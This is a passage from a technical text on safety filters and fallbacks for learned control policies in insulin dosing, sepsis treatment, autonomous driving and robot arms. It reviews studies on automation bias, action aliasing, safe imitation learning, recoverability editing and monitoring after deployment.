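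A suspension rule designed for an accurate sensor may fail with a poor one, so the FDA treats the permitted sensor as part of the controller's specification. Developers also have to test the fallback. Cruise's post-collision software needed no comparable federal approval before it went on the road, and NHTSA's recall process began after the injury.

### A learned insulin controller

Commercial insulin controllers have mostly used equations and fixed rules, but researchers have started to test neural networks on patients. *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (Kovatchev et al., 2024) trained a network to copy an existing controller's decisions, which is behaviour cloning with a program as the expert. Fifteen adults used each controller for 20 hours in a hotel under supervision.

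Glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. It was below 70 mg/dL 2.0% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original. The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which matters in a small battery-powered device.

The setting was favourable for cloning because the researchers could query the original controller for the right dose in any situation they could simulate, without relying on the states that appear in patient charts. Twenty supervised hours are also too few to reveal rare errors. A predicted-low suspension could catch some of these errors in everyday use, since it needs only a glucose forecast and not an understanding of the network, but it would not catch a network that gave too little insulin.

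### When the clinician is the filter

Insulin pumps act by themselves, but a learned sepsis policy would normally only advise a clinician, who accepts or rejects each dose. The clinician is a useful safety filter because they can get information independently of the policy. They can examine the patient and may know things that the chart leaves out, such as whether the source of infection is under control.

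People, however, are inconsistent at filtering out bad advice. One danger is over-reliance, where they accept advice they would have recognised as wrong had they decided alone. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) combined studies of clinical decision support and found that users who received incorrect advice were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who received no advice.

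Experience only partly protects clinicians from following a machine's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, the least and most experienced groups both rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% in the least experienced group and 46% in the most experienced. Reading an image differs from adjusting a drip at the bedside, but the experts in this study also had all the information they needed to overrule the machine.

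The opposite danger is alert fatigue. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides are justified because the alert is irrelevant to the patient. But a clinician who has dismissed many irrelevant alerts may dismiss the next one without reading it.

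A treatment policy could cause both problems. The OVISS rule would have started vasopressin far more often than clinicians did, so it would often disagree with the person supervising it. Some clinicians might start to ignore its advice, and others might stop questioning it. Showing a recommendation only when the expected benefit is large would reduce interruptions, but this relies on the policy's own estimate of the benefit, which may be wrong.

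Researchers have to test the clinician and the policy together, because a study that scores only the policy's recommendations cannot measure how many bad ones a tired clinician would accept.

### When a safe fallback exists

A fallback must remain safe until the danger passes or someone takes over. How long that takes varies greatly between machines and treatments.

| Situation | Possible fallback | When the fallback can cause harm |
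|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead of a car | Brake to a stop | The car stops on a railway crossing or in fast traffic |
| Car after a collision | Stay still or pull over | Someone is under the car, or other traffic is approaching |
| Predicted low glucose | Suspend insulin | The suspension lasts for hours, or the sensor reading is falsely low |
| Glucose sensor fails | Return to the programmed insulin rate | The patient's needs have changed, for instance during exercise |
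| Vasopressor controller fails | Hold the last dose and call a clinician | Blood pressure changes before anyone arrives |

Braking works in most traffic because a stationary car needs little further control and other drivers can usually see it. Suspending insulin works at first because insulin from earlier doses is still active and low glucose is usually the more urgent danger. After several hours, the earlier insulin wears off and the suspension becomes dangerous, so a pump needs a rule for restarting delivery as well as one for stopping it.

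Stopping a vasopressor leaves little time to respond, because the body clears norepinephrine within minutes. Holding the last dose is safer, but that dose may be the controller's mistake. A ward could instead return to the last clinician-approved dose, provided it is recent enough to suit the patient's current condition. Either fallback is safe only while the patient's condition stays roughly the same, so the filter's safety also depends on how quickly a nurse can reach the bed.

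## Where training-time and run-time safety fail to match

A fallback helps only if a filter triggers it, and a policy trained under a constraint may run without any filter. Other policies run behind a filter that was not used in their training, so each correction can put them in a situation their training did not cover.

### An average limit can hide a group

Suppose a hospital tests a dosing policy on 1,000 patients and accepts an unsafe dose in at most 2% of them, or 20 patients. If unsafe doses occur at random, every patient faces a 2% risk. But the policy would also meet the limit if it gave an unsafe dose to all 20 patients with severe kidney disease and to none of the other 980.

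Training can even encourage this, because a policy that maximises reward under an average limit uses its permitted violations where they earn the most reward. If high doses raise the reward most in one group of patients, that group gets them. The same could happen with OGSRL, the guarded sepsis method. Yan and colleagues gave it average limits but no run-time filter, so nothing would check the dose when one of the 20 patients arrives.

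Designers can set a separate limit for each group, but they have to know the groups in advance, and small groups provide weak evidence. If none of 20 test patients in a group has a violation, the group's true violation rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). A run-time dose ceiling that accounts for kidney function would check every dose for every patient.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits that hold only on average can permit rare but catastrophic failures. It requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. In medicine, this requirement could apply only to avoidable events such as an overdose.

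### Filters that push a policy off its data

Adding a filter to a finished policy creates a different problem. Suppose a policy cloned from human drivers approaches the broken-down lorry too fast, and a predictive filter brakes hard and steers partly into the next lane. The car is now almost stationary and at an angle, a position that hardly appears in the log. The policy's next proposal may be poor, so the filter intervenes again, and the car may never get past the lorry even if it avoids a collision every time. This resembles the compounding error of a cloned policy, except that the filter causes the departure from the data.

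The system can also oscillate when a policy that does not account for its filter repeatedly proposes unsafe actions, as in studies cited by Oh and colleagues.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, designed a filter that avoids taking the policy to unfamiliar places. They worked with robot arms controlled by *diffusion policies*, networks that turn random noise into a sequence of actions by refining it in steps. Their path-consistent filter, PACS, works as follows:

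1. The policy proposes a sequence of movements, and PACS fits a smooth trajectory through those the arm will carry out before the policy plans again.
2. PACS calculates all the space the arm could occupy if it follows the trajectory briefly and then brakes to a stop along it. It also calculates all the space that nearby people or objects could reach in that time, allowing for measurement errors.
3. If the two spaces do not overlap, the arm continues. If they do, the arm carries out the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. For tasks that involve touching someone, PACS permits contact below an injury threshold.

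A filter based on a barrier function typically pushes the arm sideways, away from the person. PACS changes only the timing of the arm's movement, keeping it on the path the policy planned. Römer and colleagues also leave explicit speed readings out of the policy's inputs, so that stopping the arm does not in itself produce an unfamiliar input.

Römer and colleagues ran each of three simulated tasks 100 times with a ball moving around the table. The arm completed 4% of the runs with a barrier-function filter and 69% with PACS in its no-contact mode. With PACS's trajectory planner but no safety checks, it completed 70%, so the checks barely affected the completion rate. With the policy's usual controller, which has neither the planner nor a filter, it completed 91%. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop from 91% to 70%, which was largest in one task, to small errors in converting the policy's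 commands into joint movements.

In a physical test, the arm sorted blocks while a person reached for others on the same table. It succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with PACS, 43% with the barrier function and 77% with no filter. The unfiltered arm broke the safety rule in every run, and the arm with PACS never did. The barrier function often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, according to recorded arm positions, which supports the explanation. Only one barrier-function design was tested, and another might do better than 4%.

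Stopping on the path works when the obstacle will move. A car using this method would stop behind the stationary lorry and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. A driving policy also needs the car's speed as an input, so being stopped on a motorway would be unlike the demonstrations it learned from.

### Which action gets the credit

Another option is to train the policy with the filter switched on. In the earlier barrier-function example, a car 50 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s had to brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 0 and the filter changes it to −2.5 m/s². The learning algorithm then has to credit the reward to one of the two actions.

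If the learner attributes the outcome to the action the policy proposed, it learns what happens when the policy proposes zero acceleration and the filter corrects it. This estimate is right as long as the filter stays on. Without the filter, it is wrong because it makes holding speed look as safe as braking.

If the algorithm credits the executed action, it learns the value of braking at 2.5 m/s², and that value is correct with or without a filter. But it gets no data on the proposed actions the filter blocks, so it can greatly overestimate the value of holding the speed, just as offline reinforcement learning can overestimate the value of an untried dose.

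In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare two ways to train a policy with a filter that replaces each unsafe action the policy proposes with the closest safe one. The first treats the filter as part of the environment and credits the outcome to the proposed action. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy network and calculates how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. They prove that, under mild assumptions, both have the same best achievable value.

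Both suffer from *action aliasing*, which means that different unsafe proposals lead to the same executed action. In the example, the filter turns proposals of 0, 1 and 2 m/s² into −2.5, and all three earn the same reward. The learner therefore gets no sign that 0 is closer to safety than 2. If u is the proposal, the executed action is

$$a = \min(u,\,-2.5), \qquad \frac{da}{du} = 0 \;\text{ for } u > -2.5$$

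The zero slope removes the learning signal when the filter is part of the policy network. If the filter is instead part of the environment, a second network estimates the value of each proposal and only approximates the flat region. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm with the filter inside the policy, but with suitable corrections this version matched or outperformed the one with the filter in the environment on a range of tasks.

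The usual correction subtracts a penalty proportional to the size of the intervention. With a weight of 1, proposals of 0, 1 and 2 lose 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 points, so the policy learns to move towards −2.5. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including tests on a real quadrotor, in which proportional penalties often worked better than constant ones or none. But the designer again must choose a weight, and if it is too small, the policy will keep relying on the filter.

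### Training towards the corrected action

The designer can also use the filter's corrections as training targets for the policy. This is attractive if the finished policy has to run without a filter, for instance because the filter is too slow.

A policy trained behind a filter may be unsafe without it, because the filter guarantees only that the executed action is safe, whatever the policy proposes. In the example, a policy that always proposes full acceleration could complete its training without a collision and then hit the lorry the first time it runs without the filter.

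Cao and colleagues' racing method from 2025 added a safety term to the cloning loss, which requires a weight. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, show why this is a problem for a loss based on the squared distance to the corrected action. Suppose the expert's action is 0 and the filter requires −2.5 or less. With a safety weight λ, training minimises

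$$\tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u+2.5)^2 \qquad\text{for } u > -2.5$$

The minimum is at u = −2.5λ/(1+λ), so no finite weight λ gives the full 2.5 m/s² of braking. The policy brakes at 2.27 m/s² when λ is 10 and at 2.48 m/s² when λ is 100. Large weights also require smaller training steps.

Their method alternates between imitation and safety instead of adding the two losses. Each cycle has two parts:

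1. Adjust the network once to bring its actions closer to the expert's.
2. Run the network's actions through the filter and adjust the network towards the corrected actions. Repeat this several times, recalculating the corrections each time and increasing the number of repetitions as training proceeds.

Cao and Borrelli tested this on a simulated racing car. The expert was a conventional controller, and they collected data with DAgger. The filter checked 57 candidate actions and accepted those after which the car could still brake and steer back to the centre line. The trained networks drove without a filter, starting from 120 positions for each training run and driving up to 12 laps at a time. A violation meant going outside the track limits or turning more than 90 degrees off course.

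| Driver | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with run-time filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Plain cloning | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Safety penalty, best weight (0.1) | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Safety penalty, weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Interleaved training, weight 10 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Interleaved training cut violations from 15.3% to 1.0% without slowing the car. Cloning the filtered expert left violations at 6.7%, so safe demonstrations alone do not produce a safe policy. Interleaved training still depends on the weight, which sets the size of the safety adjustments. At weights of 1 or less, 12.7% of runs had a violation, a higher rate than with the best penalty.

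Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, violations on the training states disappear as the number of safety adjustments grows. This does not explain the racing result, because the conditions did not hold there. The filter corrected only 6% to 7.5% of the states, and most of the change from each round of safety adjustments fell on states that needed none.

The benefit came instead from the data, because early safety adjustments changed where the learner drove and the expert therefore labelled safer situations. When Cao and Borrelli trained a plain clone from scratch on data from an interleaved run, 3.6% of its runs had a violation, compared with 30.6% for a clone trained on data from a plain run. Seven violations in 720 runs is about one for every 1.8 hours of driving, and Cao and Borrelli still consider a run-time filter sensible.

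### What filtering costs

In the racing test, the run-time filter removed all of the expert's violations and made its laps 0.9% slower. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not reduce the performance a policy eventually reaches, although many researchers assume that filtering always reduces performance somewhat and interferes with learning.

Oh and colleagues treat a perfect filter, which overrides only actions that could leave the largest safe set, as part of the environment. They prove three results:

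- The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the policy proposes.
- A learning algorithm that converges in ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter.
- If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

The last result holds because a perfect filter never changes a safe action. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so it earns its full reward with the filter in place. No other policy can earn more behind the filter, because it too would execute only safe actions.

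The proof requires the same filter in training and in use, a start inside the safe set, and surroundings whose behaviour does not change over time. It also covers only the performance that learning eventually reaches. Markgraf and colleagues note that a 2023 benchmark of provably safe reinforcement learning, by Krasowski and colleagues, reported performance problems linked to action aliasing. This is consistent with the theorem, because a filter can make the best policy harder to find without ruling it out.

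Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal or drive fast around a circle without hitting walls or pillars. They trained neural approximations of a perfect filter. One version checked each proposed action by simulation, as model predictive shielding does, and had no violations in five training runs on either task. Another version relied on a network's estimate of safety and had some violations, but fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter.

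Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those from the standard methods. In the circle task, the simulating filter led to faster learning and higher reward, perhaps because the robot spent less time crashing into walls. However, the researchers had already trained the filters in the simulator, and the violation counts cover only the task policy's later training.

A filter can still make the policy fail at its task. The barrier function in Römer and colleagues' tests prevented most runs from succeeding, and two of the three filters in the earlier corridor test kept the robot from its goal. How much a filter reduces success depends on how many safe actions it blocks and on whether the policy can cope with the situations that follow a correction.

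### Correcting a policy until it can take over again

An ordinary filter does not check whether the driving policy could keep the car safe on its own, so it may return control in a state that leads to another intervention. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) target the policy's own ability to keep the car safe.

They define a policy's *feasible set* as the states from which it would stay safe forever without help. The *recoverable set* contains the states outside it from which corrections can bring the car safely back. The method keeps the original policy π unchanged and adds a learned correction δ:

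$$\pi_r(s) = \pi(s) + g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

The gate g is 1 in the recoverable set and 0 in the feasible set, where the car drives exactly as before. Training rewards the correction for returning the car to the feasible set quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99, getting back after ten steps scores about 0.90, getting back after 100 steps scores about 0.37, and crashing on the way scores 0.

In practice, neural networks estimate both sets. The gate opens when the estimated feasibility falls below 0.3 and recovery looks possible, and closes when feasibility rises above 0.9. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the gate from opening and closing rapidly.

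In one simulated scene, the car is slowing for a red light when another vehicle enters its path from the side. The original policy keeps slowing, and the two vehicles collide. The edited policy makes three corrections, each lasting less than a second, and speeds up to get past. When Guan and Li removed either of the first two corrections, the car crashed. The networks' training labels mark only collisions and leaving the drivable area as failures, so they do not discourage the car from breaking a traffic rule to avoid a collision.

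The main test covered 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded urban driving. The original policy crashed or left the drivable area in 244 of them. Guan and Li compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning that adjusted the whole network on the same training data.

| Outcome | Original policy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Recoverability editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired | – | 111 of 244 (45.5%) | 117 of 244 (48.0%) |
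| Safe scenarios kept safe | – | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 726 | 140 |

The abstract reports a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but this leaves out the 13 scenarios that became unsafe. With these included, the number of unsafe scenarios fell by 43%. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixed almost as many scenarios but tripled the total number of unsafe ones, because it made previously safe driving unsafe. It was a weak baseline because it trained only on scenarios where the original policy had failed, so it was likely to lose other skills. Guan and Li did not compare their method with an ordinary run-time filter.

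The safety guarantee assumes that the sets are exact and that disturbances always leave the car inside one of them. The networks only approximate these sets, and they learned from recorded simulations of limited length. The correction was active 39% of the time in the originally unsafe scenarios and still failed in 127 of them. In some of these, the car may have had no way to return to safety, while in others the networks may have misjudged the situation.

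### Change after deployment

A policy and its protection can match at first and later stop matching. Oh and colleagues note that engineers can reuse one filter for any number of policies, but only while the system's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. Other forms of protection depend on different things, so a change can invalidate one without affecting another.

A new road surface or heavier load changes how a car brakes, which affects filters and inferred constraints. A new hospital changes the mix of patients. If 10% of patients admitted there have severe kidney disease instead of 2%, the unchanged policy from the first example gives unsafe doses to 10% of patients. A guardian fitted at the old hospital is still based on that hospital's patients.

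A new sensor can shift every reading slightly. If a new blood-pressure monitor reads 5 mmHg too high, a policy will give too little vasopressor, and a filter that uses the same readings will not catch the error. A model update affects recoverability editing most directly, because its networks estimate what one policy can handle and take that policy's internal features as inputs. An ordinary filter does not depend on the policy in this way, but a new policy may use parts of the filter that the old one never did.

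Monitoring can reveal many of these changes before they show up in outcomes. A hospital can keep a copy of the guardian running to count how many patients fall outside the training data. Engineers can compare predicted and actual braking distances, and track how often the filter intervenes. If a filter normally intervenes for 2% of patients, chance alone would usually give between 11 and 29 interventions among 1,000 patients, so 40 would warrant an investigation. A sudden drop to zero would too, since a filter that has lost a sensor may stop intervening. The hospital should also break these counts down by patient group, because a stable average can hide a change in one group.

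Recalibration means adjusting the protection to new measurements. If a car stopped at most 6 metres beyond the predicted point in 990 of its last 1,000 stops, engineers can subtract 6 metres from the filter's margin. In the barrier example, this reduces the margin from 10 metres to 4, and the filter then requires braking at 4 m/s² instead of 2.5. The adjustment holds only while new stops resemble recent ones, so it would not cover the first icy morning of winter.

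Recalibrating a guardian is riskier. If the new hospital refits it to local records, the guardian immediately classifies the new patients as familiar, even though the policy has not been trained to treat them. The hospital has to retrain and retest the policy as well. It can first run the policy silently, recording recommendations without showing them to clinicians, to find unfamiliar patients and implausible doses without putting anyone at risk.

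Records collected after deployment can also introduce errors when used for retraining. If a filter blocks all doses above a ceiling, later records will contain no such doses, and an inverse constraint method could wrongly attribute the ceiling to clinicians' judgement. A guardian refitted to those records would also classify the policy's usual actions as familiar practice. Hospitals and carmakers can avoid both errors by logging the proposed action, the executed action and which person or system made the final choice.

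The table compares the main forms of protection.

| Mechanism | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost limit in training | Policies that are unsafe for many patients or on many drives | Harm concentrated in a small group |
| Constraint inferred from experts | Dangers that experts gave up reward to avoid | Dangers that experts had no reason to approach, and errors in the assumed reward |
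| Guardian in training | Inflated values for unfamiliar treatments | Harmful common practice, and unfamiliar patients who arrive later |
| Filter added after training | Actions that its model predicts will lead to failure | Sensor blind spots, and poor decisions by the policy after a correction |
| Path-consistent filter | Collisions with moving people or objects | Stationary obstacles that block the path for good |
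| Training and use with the same filter | Repeated clashes between policy and filter | Failures after someone removes the filter or conditions change |
| Interleaved training without a run-time filter | Most violations in conditions like those in training | Rare violations and unfamiliar states |
| Recoverability editing | Departures from which the original policy can resume safely | States with no way back, and states the networks misjudge |
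| Monitoring and recalibration | Gradual changes in patients, sensors or braking | The first failures after a sudden change |
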